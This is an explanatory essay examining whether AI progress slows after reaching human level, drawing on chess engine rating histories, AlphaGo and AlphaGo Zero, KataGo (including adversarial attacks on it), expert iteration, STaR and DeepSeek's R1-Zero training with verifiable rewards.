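We mostly can't tell from these records whether progress slowed after AI passed human level. The Go and StarCraft records cover only two or three years above human level, and the retinopathy figures stop at expert level. In draughts, progress had a natural end in 2007, when researchers worked out how either side can always force a draw.

AI Impacts reports slower progress on ImageNet after 2015, when the error rate was already down to 4.5 percent. Even a perfect program in 2020 would have meant an improvement of only 0.9 percentage points a year, compared with 3.6 from 2012 to 2015. Whether progress slowed before 2015 depends on the scale. The best program's error rate fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 15.3 percent in 2012 and 4.5 percent in 2015. Progress slowed from about 6.5 percentage points a year to 3.6, but in log-odds it sped up slightly, from 0.39 a year to 0.45.

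Chess is therefore the only case with a long record, on one open-ended scale, of performance both below and above that of the best human. A separate project, *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, began with the same question as AI Impacts but changed direction, partly because researchers had tested some programs only against experts.

The slow crossings are evidence against the view that AI always passes quickly through the human range. They are weaker evidence against the copying argument, because a program like Deep Blue relied heavily on calculation. Calendar time is also a poor measure of effort. DeepMind announced its StarCraft project in November 2016 and beat MaNa about two years later, so most of the 21 years had passed before the project began.

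### What a fair test needs

A fair test needs a scale that continues well beyond the best human. One way to build such a scale is to join easy and hard tests together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They assumed that a model with capability *C*, on a test with difficulty *D*, scores

1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

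where *α* depends on how widely the test's questions vary in difficulty. Models that have taken both an old test and a new one show how much harder the new one is.

On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year overall. The rate nearly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69, and showed no sign of slowing by late 2025. The combined scale is better evidence than any single test's percentages, but it averages many skills and can hide a slowdown in one of them. Errors in the tests' answer keys also affect it. In simulations where the rate never changed, the researchers' method still reported an acceleration 38 percent of the time, so an apparent change in the rate over a short record may be due to chance.

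The test also needs enough results both below and above the best human's score, with people and models taking it under the same conditions. Ho and colleagues' scale doesn't mark where the best human falls, so we can use it to see whether AI progress is speeding up or slowing down, but not whether a change happened near human level.

Finally, a fair test needs a record of the resources used for each result. Ho and colleagues estimate that with no growth in the computing power used for training, capability would rise by about 0.3 units a year instead of 0.55, though the figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. Near expert level, such a drop could easily be mistaken for a catch-up slowdown. Spending during the test also matters, because a model may score higher simply by working longer on each problem. Adamczewski and Bloom give every model the same budget of $300 per problem.

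## Did chess engines slow down after beating the world champion?

Computer chess comes closest to meeting these requirements. Testers have rated chess programs, or *engines*, since the 1980s and recorded which computer each one ran on. Engines also learned very little by copying people's games, so we can use them to check whether progress slows near human level even in systems that didn't depend on human examples.

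### How a classical engine chooses a move

A classical engine has two main parts. The *evaluation function* turns a position into a number, and the *search* looks at positions that could come up later in the game. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* gives typical values for the pieces. A knight or bishop is worth 3 to 3.5 pawns, a rook about 5 and a queen 8.5 to 10. The engine adds up these values and adjusts the total for factors such as king safety.

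Suppose the engine's queen can take a pawn, but the opponent can then capture the queen. An engine that looks only one move ahead calculates a gain of 1 and takes the pawn. An engine that also looks at the replies calculates a net loss of about 8 and plays something else. It works backwards from the last positions it examined, choosing the best move for whichever side is to play.

With 35 legal moves at each turn, an engine looking ten turns ahead would have to examine almost 3 quadrillion positions. Engines save work by dropping a move as soon as one reply shows that it is worse than a move they have already examined. According to Regan, this cuts the effective number of options to about six per turn, or 60 million positions over ten turns. With later shortcuts, engines examine unpromising moves less deeply, which cuts the effective number to under two per turn, at some risk of missing a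 good move.

Engines got some knowledge from people. Programmers decided what the evaluation should count, and for years they set its weights by hand, though more recently they have relied on huge numbers of test games. But the search doesn't copy anyone's moves, and a faster computer improves it without any new human knowledge.

Experts disagreed about how far deeper search could take chess engines. In 1990 Hans Berliner and colleagues concluded from matches between versions of their own engine that deeper search, without more chess knowledge, would not reach world championship level in the foreseeable future. The team behind Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, projected a rating of 3,400. Regan places Deep Blue between the two forecasts. In 1997 Deep Blue, with 480 purpose-built chess chips, beat world champion Garry Kasparov 3½ to 2½.

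### Ratings before and after 1997

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) published ratings of engines from 1984 to 2023. Another group of volunteers, CCRL, still does. The table shows the leader of the SSDF list at the end of selected years, and the leader of CCRL's list for fast games in July 2021 and May 2026. The July 2021 entry is from Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), and the May 2026 entry is from CCRL (2026). Ratings on the two lists aren't comparable.

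| Year | Engine | List | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | SSDF | 1,631 |
| 1990 | Mephisto Portorose | SSDF | 2,138 |
| 1997 | HIARCS 6.0 | SSDF | 2,418 |
| 2001 | Chess Tiger 14.0 | SSDF | 2,709 |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | SSDF | 2,902 |
| 2008 | Deep Rybka 3 | SSDF | 3,238 |
| 2016 | Komodo 9.1 | SSDF | 3,366 |
| 2020 | Stockfish 12 | SSDF | 3,573 |
| 2023 | Leela Chess Zero | SSDF | 3,586 |
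| 2021 | Stockfish 14 | CCRL | 3,745 |
| 2026 | Stockfish 17.1 | CCRL | 3,792 |

The top SSDF rating rose by 61 points a year from 1984 to 1997 and by 50 a year from 1997 to 2020. Most of that difference comes from a 196-point jump in the first year. Measured from 1985, the rate before Deep Blue's victory was 49 points a year, almost the same as afterwards.

Deep Blue was a supercomputer, though, and SSDF tested engines on ordinary computers. Those engines didn't pass the human record of 2,882 until 2006. The top rating rose by 58 points a year before then and by 40 a year from 2006 to 2023. That drop of about 30 percent is much smaller than the one in the worked curve. Much of the drop comes from the last three years of the period, when the top rating rose by only 13 points in total.

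AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* also finds very regular progress in the SSDF ratings from 1984 to 2018, apart from a jump in 2008. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) relies mainly on the same ratings, so it isn't independent confirmation.

### How much came from faster computers?

The leading engine ran at 4 megahertz in 1984, 200 in 1997, and 3,600 megahertz on several processor cores in 2020. Steady progress in Elo points therefore required rapidly growing computing power, and faster hardware could have hidden slower improvement in the software.

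SSDF used the same computer for years at a time, so we can estimate how much of the rating gains came from software. On one machine, the top rating rose from 2,709 in 2001 to 2,935 in 2007, or 38 points a year. In 2008 SSDF introduced a faster computer and the engine Rybka 3 at about the same time, and the top rating rose by 303 points. AI Impacts quotes a report that the average engine on the list gained 120 points then. If those 120 points came from the hardware, Rybka 3 contributed about 180. Adding those 180 points to the later gains on the new computer gives about 35 points a year from 2007 to 2016. On the next computer, the top rating rose by 43 points a year from 2017 to 2021.

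By this rough estimate, the pace of software progress hardly changed in the fifteen years after engines on ordinary computers passed the best human. But developers use computers to test their changes, so cheaper computing power probably helped improve the software too.

Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) tested Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016, with limits on how many positions it could examine, to imitate older computers. A revised version, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), estimates that Stockfish 8 running on a 1997 home computer would have matched Kasparov. Engines running on the home computers of their own day didn't reach that level until about 2006. At that level, the roughly ten years of software progress between those engines and Stockfish 8 therefore improved play about as much as ten years of better hardware.

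Hippke also ran Rebel 6.0, a strong engine from the 1990s, on a modern computer. It lost all 1,000 games against a recent Stockfish, which showed only that the gap was enormous. Hippke then compared two versions closer in strength, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much computing power to match the newer one, but affordable processors had become only 8 times faster. Giving Stockfish 3 that eightfold increase closed between 30 and 50 percent of the gap, depending on which ratings we use. Better software accounted for the rest, at least in fast games, the only kind Hippke tested.

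The experiments with Stockfish 8 also show how much each doubling of computing power is worth. This table groups Hippke's results to smooth out some of the noise:

| Positions examined per move | Rating | Points gained per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 17,100 | 1,903 to 2,439 | 268 |
| 17,100 to 136,500 | 2,439 to 2,977 | 179 |
| 136,500 to 1.1 million | 2,977 to 3,205 | 76 |
| 1.1 million to 17.5 million | 3,205 to 3,302 | 24 |

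Each doubling of the positions searched per move adds less playing strength than the last, starting well below human level. Stockfish 8 didn't learn by copying people, so its shrinking gains come from ordinary diminishing returns. The same pattern in another AI system wouldn't by itself show that it had run out of people to copy. Gains also fall off later in some engines than in others: in a similar test, Houdini 3 kept gaining at least 70 points per doubling up to about 4 million positions per move, compared with about 1 million for Stockfish 8.

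### The change to neural evaluation

In 2020, Stockfish 12 began to evaluate positions with a small neural network called *NNUE*, short for "efficiently updatable neural network". Neural networks are usually much slower than hand-written formulas, which would leave less time for search. NNUE avoids most of this slowdown because a chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the engine can update its previous calculation instead of starting again.

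Stockfish 12 ended 2020 rated 44 points higher on SSDF's list than Stockfish 10, the leader a year earlier, on the same type of computer. The leader had gained 27 points the year before. The 44 points include every other improvement across two releases, so they don't isolate the effect of NNUE. But even with a major change of method, the year's gain was fairly ordinary for this list.

Stockfish 16.1, released in February 2024, removed the last of the engine's hand-written evaluation. The Stockfish project measured a gain of up to 27 Elo points over the previous version, so losing the programmers' chess knowledge evidently did the engine no lasting harm.

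Stockfish now learns a good deal by copying another engine. For Stockfish 19, released in 2026, the Stockfish project trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a network from Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned by playing against itself. This is a kind of distillation. Leela already plays far better than any person, so copying it doesn't hold Stockfish near human level.

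### Can we trust ratings above human level?

An Elo rating depends on a player's opponents, and top engines now play almost entirely against one another. SSDF used games against people to calibrate its list in 2000, but strong engines have played few serious games against people since the mid-2000s. Pohl (2026), in *Stefan Pohl Computer Chess*, publishes ratings in "Celo", for computer Elo, because superhuman engines have no realistic human rating. Even two lists from the same testers can differ widely. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates the engine Reckless 0.9.0 at 3,766 on CCRL's list for fast games but 4,101 on its list for chess with shuffled starting positions.

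We therefore can't be sure when engines on ordinary computers passed the best human, but matches suggest it was around 2006. Vladimir Kramnik, who took Kasparov's title in 2000, drew a match with Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew with Deep Junior in 2003. In 2006 Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2. The exact date matters little here, because engine ratings rose at similar rates for many years before and after 2006.

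Regan tried to avoid the problem by rating players on the quality of their moves, as judged by Rybka 3. This puts people and engines on one scale without any games between them. The method gives Deep Blue a rating of 2,850, give or take 190, for its moves against Kasparov in 1997. Regan concludes that progress in Elo points flattens over time, but the method loses precision above about 3,000, which is the range where we would look for a slowdown.

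Another problem is that the leading engines draw about 75 to 90 percent of their games, according to CCRL's figures, compared with about 25 percent for engines rated near 2,600. Graham Banks, a CCRL tester, wrote in a reply to Barua (2024), *Why is CCRL Outdated when it comes to Stockfish?*, that the top engines search so deeply that they have trouble beating each other from balanced openings, so their ratings bunch together.

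Suppose one engine wins three games for every one it loses. If a quarter of all games are draws, it scores 69 percent, which is a lead of 137 points under the Elo formula. If 80 percent are draws, it scores 55 percent and its lead is only 35 points, about a quarter as large, even though its ratio of wins to losses is the same.

This could explain much of the recent flattening. The top rating on CCRL's list rose by only 47 points between Stockfish 14 in 2021 and Stockfish 17.1 in 2026. In the Stockfish project's own tests, Stockfish 16 gained up to 50 points over version 15, Stockfish 17 up to 46 over version 16, and Stockfish 17.1 up to 20 over version 17. These gains add up to as much as 116 points, not counting the step from version 14 to 15. But the project's figures probably overstate the gains in general strength. Hippke found a gap of 631 points between versions 3 and 13 in tests between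 Stockfish versions, but a gap of 379 on CCRL's list, which includes many other engines.

We can partly avoid the problem by asking how much less computing power an engine needs to play equally well. Hippke's factor of 32 over eight years is about 1.5 a year. The Stockfish project says version 17, from 2024, analyses games at least six times faster than version 14 at roughly the same quality, which is a factor of about 1.8 a year. On this measure, software progress didn't slow. The comparison is loose, because the two figures come from different kinds of test, and because extra computing power helps top engines so little that it can take many times more of it to match even a modest improvement in play.

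Chess is therefore good evidence against the claim that progress slows near human level under every training method. A system that never depended on human examples need not slow at the level people reach. But chess doesn't tell us what happens to systems that do depend on human examples, such as a language model trained on text.

Chess engines may be approaching a limit of their own. The University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), a set of seminar notes, describes an engine that can score at least 25 percent against any possible opponent, for instance by drawing half its games and losing the rest. No opponent could then score more than 75 percent, which corresponds to an Elo lead of about 190 points. According to the notes, the best engines are plausibly already this good, provided they vary their moves a little so that nobody can prepare for them. In that case, even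 a perfect player would be rated only about 200 points above Stockfish 17. The gap between Stockfish 17 and the best human is already several times larger.

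## What did Go programs gain when they stopped copying people?

Go shows better than chess what happens when a program stops copying people, because DeepMind trained some versions of AlphaGo on human games and one without them. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Each tries to surround more territory than the other, and a player captures stones by surrounding them completely.

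### How AlphaGo used human games

The first AlphaGo had two neural networks. DeepMind trained the *policy network* to predict the moves of human experts, then improved it with reinforcement learning. The policy network also played games against itself, and DeepMind used those games to train a *value network* to predict the winner from any position. During a match, AlphaGo looked ahead mainly along moves that the policy network gave a high probability.

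This version beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. A stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. DeepMind trained the stronger version's value network on games that the full AlphaGo system had played against itself, and repeated the process several times. AlphaGo was therefore already learning from its own games when it passed human level.

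### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the version that DeepMind introduced in 2017, AlphaGo Zero. It had the rules of Go but no human games, and began by playing at random. It used a single network, which gave each possible move a probability and estimated who would win. Training repeated five steps:

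1. **Search.** In each position, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows promising moves until it reaches a position the search hasn't examined, where the network estimates the winner. The program averages these estimates for every move along the way.
2. **Play.** The program plays a move, favouring those that the search tried most often.
3. **Score.** At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner.
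4. **Learn.** Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to the results of the search, and its estimates closer to the actual winner.
5. **Test.** The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far, and replaces it if it wins more than 55 percent.

The search has to find good moves that the network underrates. At each point it picks the move with the highest total of two numbers, the move's average result so far and a bonus:

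*c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

Here *P* is the network's probability for the move, *N* is the number of simulations from that position so far, *n* is the number that tried this move, and *c* is a constant. Suppose *c* is 1 and there have been 100 simulations. A move with *P* = 0.5 that the search has tried 49 times gets a bonus of 0.1. An untried move with *P* = 0.1 gets a bonus of 1, so the search will probably try it soon.

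Suppose the network gives move A 60 percent and move B 10 percent, but the search finds that A loses several stones ten moves later. The search might end up trying A 200 times and B 1,200 times out of 1,600. Training then pushes the network towards those shares, 12.5 percent for A and 75 percent for B. In a similar position later, the search starts with B and can look further ahead.

Training does this by reducing the following quantity, along with a small term that discourages very large weights:

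(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*

The first part is the error in predicting the winner, where *z* is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and *v* is the network's estimate. The second part measures how far the network's probabilities *p* are from the search's shares *π*, summed over all moves. Developers now use similar loops, known as *expert iteration*, to train language models.

### A copy that predicted better and played worse

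To compare self-play with imitation, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on games people had played on an online Go server. The network trained on human games was stronger at first, but the self-taught one beat it within 24 hours of training.

On a separate set of professional games, the human-trained network correctly predicted the professional's move 54.3 percent of the time, compared with 49.0 percent for the self-taught network after three days of training. Yet the human-trained network did not play better. Prediction accuracy counts every move equally, but one blunder can outweigh a hundred sensible moves in a game.

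The self-taught network predicted the winners of the professional games better than the human-trained network did. Its error was 0.177, compared with 0.207 for the human-trained network and 0.25 for calling every game even. (One sentence in the paper reverses this result, but the figures are clear.) Part of the difference may come from the training, because Silver and colleagues gave predicting the winner only a hundredth of the usual weight in the human-trained network.

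The human-trained network learned from amateurs, so this comparison doesn't show that imitation stops at the level of the best player. It does show that self-play could rediscover much of what people knew. AlphaGo Zero found several corner sequences that professionals commonly play, then began to choose new variations over them. It learned about ladders, a way of chasing stones across the board, only late in its training, although human beginners learn about them early.

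### How much came from dropping human games?

Silver and colleagues rated the versions of AlphaGo in a tournament with five seconds of thinking time per move. They included the results against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol because ratings based only on games between versions of AlphaGo would have been unrealistically high.

| Version | Human games in training? | Chips used to play | Rating | Main result |
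|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 | Beat Fan Hui |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes, at the start | 4 TPUs | 4,858 | Beat top professionals 60–0 online |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

GPUs are graphics chips, and TPUs are chips that Google designed for neural networks.

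A smaller AlphaGo Zero had already beaten AlphaGo Lee 100–0 after three days of training. Leaving out human games seems to explain only part of the improvement, because AlphaGo Master also learned from them. DeepMind first trained Master on human games and then used the same learning method as for AlphaGo Zero. Master achieved more than three quarters of the 1,446-point gain from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Zero.

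The network's design also mattered. When Silver and colleagues trained different designs on the same self-play games, a newer type of network added over 600 points, and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more. These gains may not simply add to the others, but they are large enough to account for most of the difference between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero.

That leaves a gap of 327 points between Master and AlphaGo Zero. Some of it may come from Master's hand-designed inputs or from differences in training, so starting with human games may have lowered Master's rating by even less. Master started by copying people and still went far beyond them once it learned from its own searches. So a system doesn't have to start from scratch to avoid a plateau, but it does need some way of finding better answers than the ones it copied.

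Search was important during play as well as training. Without it, AlphaGo Zero's network chose its most probable move and had a rating of 3,055, a little below the version that beat Fan Hui, and adding search raised that rating by more than 2,100 points.

### StarCraft and chess

DeepMind's StarCraft program, AlphaStar, depended more on people. A StarCraft program that starts with random actions is very unlikely to stumble on a winning strategy, so DeepMind began with recordings of human games. It reported in 2019 that a version trained only on these recordings ranked above 84 percent of human players. DeepMind then trained AlphaStar in a league, where many versions learned by playing one another and some specialised in finding the others' weaknesses. The final version ranked above 99.8 percent of players, well past what imitation alone had achieved, but that rank doesn't establish that it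 was better than the best person.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, used self-play to learn chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), it was stronger than the programs DeepMind compared it with in all three games. AlphaGo Zero's training had been helped by the fact that a Go position is equivalent to its rotations and mirror images. AlphaZero slightly outperformed it at Go without using this fact.

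*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that in chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million. AlphaZero's network had to make up for examining almost 900 times fewer positions. AlphaZero's play in chess shows that the method works in more than one game, which answers part of Ord's worry about reinforcement learning. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so skill at chess didn't make AlphaZero any better at Go.

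### Did progress slow above human level?

AlphaGo Zero improved much more slowly after it passed human level, at least as measured by rating points gained per day. A chart in *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) shows the older program Crazy Stone with an Elo rating of about 1,900. AlphaGo Zero started far below that and passed AlphaGo Lee, rated 3,739, after 36 hours, so it gained at least 1,200 points a day on average. A larger version trained for 40 days. If it also took 36 hours to reach AlphaGo Lee's level, it gained only about 38 points a day after that.

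AlphaGo Zero had never copied anyone, so although this slowdown looks like the bend in the worked curve, the likelier cause is ordinary diminishing returns, as with Stockfish 8. Between 36 hours and 40 days, the training time doubled nearly five times, and each doubling added about 300 points on average. A 300-point lead means winning about 85 percent of games. A member of a Go forum similarly argues in *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks* that forecasts should compare a program's rating with the logarithm of its training data.

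Better methods can also reduce the computation needed for discovery. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, an open-source program that learns by self-play with about 50 times less computation than comparable programs. KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo after training for 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, while ELF OpenGo had trained for two weeks on thousands of GPUs.

Part of the saving came from giving the network more to learn from each game. AlphaGo Zero learned who won each game, but KataGo also learns which player owns each of the board's 361 points at the end. A network that learns only that it lost can't tell where on the board it went wrong. Worked answers helped language models for much the same reason, but in Go the extra information comes from the game itself, so nobody has to supply it.

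KataGo has kept improving for years. According to the project's training history, its third training run overtook the 2019 version in 12 to 14 days and was more than 700 points stronger after five months. A public run using volunteers' computers began in November 2020 and had produced over 106 million training games by November 2026. At that point, the newest network was also the strongest one with a reliable rating. In July 2026, the developers released models based on transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and described them as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones.

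According to the project's notes, KataGo's ratings may be slightly inflated because its networks play only one another. The notes also give an estimated gain of roughly 150 to 250 points from doubling a network's speed, far more than the 24 points per doubling that Stockfish 8 gained at the top of its range in chess. Go programs may therefore have more room to improve. Draws make chess ratings bunch together, but Go ratings don't have this problem because the usual scoring includes a half-point that prevents ties.

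### A match against the best human

A match in July 2026 gives a rare comparison between a Go program and a person. Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 after receiving a two-stone handicap, according to 观察者网's Chinese-language report *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. KataGo also couldn't calculate during Shin's turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

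Two stones are worth about 17 or 18 points of territory. Shin lost the first game badly, then won by 4.5 and 11.5 points, so KataGo made up part of his head start even in the games it lost. Shin may have given up some of that lead on purpose, since a player who is ahead can play safe moves and still win.

The result is surprising given how many Elo points Go programs have gained since 2016, but very large rating gains above human level could correspond to modest improvements on the board. Elo measures how often a player wins, regardless of the margin. A program that is reliably ten points of territory better than its opponent will win almost every even game, and one that is fifteen points better will win only slightly more. Three games with unequal time limits aren't enough to determine exactly how large KataGo's lead is.

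### Superhuman programs that lose to amateurs

Choi's *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI* reports that Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo in 2023. Shin's win came later, though PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls Shin the first human to defeat the program.

Pelrine used a weakness that researchers had found by using another AI. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes this AI, which they trained only to beat KataGo. It won more than 97 percent of its games. In the most effective attack, it led KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring. People can learn to use this attack without a computer's help.

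By the Elo formula, a 97 percent score means a lead of about 600 points, but the attacker isn't a better Go player than KataGo overall. An Elo rating uses one number to describe a player's strength against everyone. That doesn't work here, because Pelrine can beat KataGo, KataGo can beat top professionals, and top professionals would expect to beat Pelrine.

Self-play probably left this gap because KataGo rarely built such rings against itself and so got little practice handling them. The learner in the earlier driving example had a similar problem, because its careful teacher never left the road. A program that makes its own training data can still miss situations that only a different kind of opponent would create.

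*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that KataGo remained vulnerable even after it was trained on the attack. All the vulnerable programs used convolutional networks, which process the board in small overlapping patches. *Adversarial policies in Go* tested whether these networks were the cause by training a new program with a transformer instead. The new program played at just below superhuman level, but it was still vulnerable to the original attack and consistently lost to an adjusted version. KataGo's move to transformers in 2026 is therefore unlikely to remove the weakness by itself.

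## How do verifiable rewards take language models beyond human examples?

AlphaGo Zero could learn without human games because the rules of Go determine who wins. In mathematics and programming, a computer can similarly check work by comparing a final answer with an answer key, running a program's tests, or verifying every line of a formal proof. A *verifiable reward* is a training signal from such an automatic check. Developers can use it to train a language model on its own successful attempts, without anyone demonstrating how to solve the problem.

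### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced expert iteration independently of DeepMind's work on AlphaGo Zero. Their program had an "apprentice", a neural network that picks a move immediately, and an "expert", a slower search that looks ahead. Training repeats four steps:

1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
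2. The expert searches each position and records how often it tried each move.
3. A new apprentice learns to predict the expert's preferences.
4. The new apprentice guides the search, which makes the expert stronger.

Step 3 is imitation learning, but the apprentice copies a player better than itself, and that player improves every round.

The researchers tested the method on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. A search guided by a trained apprentice won 97 percent of its games against the same search without the apprentice. Doubling the length of the unguided search raised its win rate to only 56 percent. Later apprentices, with no search, beat experts from earlier in training. The finished program won 75.3 percent of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when each ran 10,000 simulations per move.

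The loop's speed depends on how much better the expert is than the apprentice, and on how much of that advantage the next apprentice learns. If the search stops finding better moves than the apprentice's own, the apprentice has nothing more to learn from it.

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, adapted the idea to language models. They started with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and thousands of questions with known answers. They wrote out the reasoning for only about ten of them. Their loop has five steps:

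1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for each question.
2. Software keeps the attempts that reach the right answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the software supplies the right answer as a hint and asks for reasoning that leads to it. It keeps the successful attempts and deletes the hint.
4. The researchers train a fresh copy of the original model on everything the software kept.
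5. The new model starts again at step 1, until results stop improving.

Here, checking the model's attempts against an answer key takes the place of search. The attempts that pass are better on average than its usual attempts, so the model can improve by copying them.

On a test of common-sense questions, this raised GPT-J's score to 72.5 percent, compared with 60.0 percent for a copy trained to give answers without reasoning. GPT-3, which is 30 times larger, scored 73.0 percent after similar training on answers alone, and people score 89 percent. On school mathematics problems, GPT-J's score rose from about 3 percent to only 10.7 percent, while a copy trained on answers alone scored 5.8 percent. The older and smaller GPT-2 couldn't learn even arithmetic this way, because it produced too few correct attempts to train on.

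### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek used the same basic idea on a much larger model. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company trained R1-Zero from the base version of V3 on questions in mathematics, coding and logic. The model received one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format.

R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each question. DeepSeek's method, group-relative scoring, compares each attempt with the other 15:

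score = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and we ignore the reward for format. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each right attempt then scores (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes every word of a right attempt slightly more likely in that context, and every word of a wrong attempt slightly less so, in proportion to the score. A cap and a penalty keep the model from changing too much at once.

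| Right attempts out of 16 | Score of each right attempt | Score of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A rare success gets a high score, so the model learns a lot from it. If all 16 attempts get the same result, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. Taking a majority vote over several attempts raised it to 86.7 percent. Its accuracy on the hardest problems in the MATH collection rose from about 55 to 90 percent. Its answers also grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common, although nobody had shown it how to check its work. DeepSeek estimates that the computing for this stage cost $202,000, less than 4 percent of its estimate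 for V3's final training run.

DeepSeek left out human demonstrations at this stage because it suspected they would limit what the model tried. But R1-Zero, unlike AlphaGo Zero, started from a model that was already trained, V3. V3's training text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero's results were also within the human range. The AIME is only a high school contest, and R1-Zero ranked above about 80 percent of human competitors in programming contests on the website Codeforces. The experiment is good evidence that a model can improve its reasoning without new demonstrations, but not that it can outperform the best people.

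### The exploration problem

A model must solve a problem at least once before it can learn from the success. If it solves a problem 2 percent of the time, its chance of at least one success in 64 tries is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73 percent. If it solves the problem 0.001 percent of the time, its chance in 64 tries is about 0.06 percent, and it would need around 130,000 tries to reach 73 percent.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a proof that these methods cannot make progress if the starting model never produces a correct answer. Go doesn't have this problem because one side always wins when a program plays itself, so even a very weak program produces games it can learn from.

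The hints in *STaR* are one way around the problem. Zelikman and colleagues found that without hints, the loop stopped improving once the model could solve no new problems. Another way is to start with easier problems. When GPT-J learned addition without hints, it was generally poor at adding numbers of a given length until it could add numbers one digit shorter. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on problems in a well-chosen order can take a model beyond its starting abilities.

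### New ability or greater reliability?

If training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 2 to 50 percent, the model becomes much more useful, but it could already solve the problem occasionally. Researchers disagree about whether training with verifiable rewards does more than make such successes more frequent.

The usual test is *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is right. Pass@1 can rise just because a model has become more reliable. If pass@256 rises, the model is probably solving problems that it could almost never solve before.

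*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards on mathematics, coding and problems with images. Most were versions of Qwen with 7 to 32 billion weights. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. The table shows results for a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on 821 competition mathematics problems it had not trained on.

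| Training steps | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The original model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the original had also solved. To check whether some of the original's successes could have been lucky guesses, the researchers read its reasoning on the 25 hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one attempt with sound reasoning for 24 of them.

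In expert iteration terms, a model with one attempt is the apprentice, and the same model with 256 attempts and a checker is the expert. Both kept improving in Hex, but in this table the apprentice improves while the expert gets slightly worse, so repeating the loop would eventually leave the apprentice with nothing to learn from the expert.

Yue and colleagues also tested a model trained to copy R1, and it solved more problems than the original model it was built from, however many attempts each was given. In these experiments, copying enabled models to solve new problems, while trial and error only made them more reliable on problems they could already solve, as we would expect from the copying argument. They suggest that language allows so many possible outputs that a model has to rely on its existing habits to produce anything sensible, so it rarely finds a method far from the ones it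 already uses.

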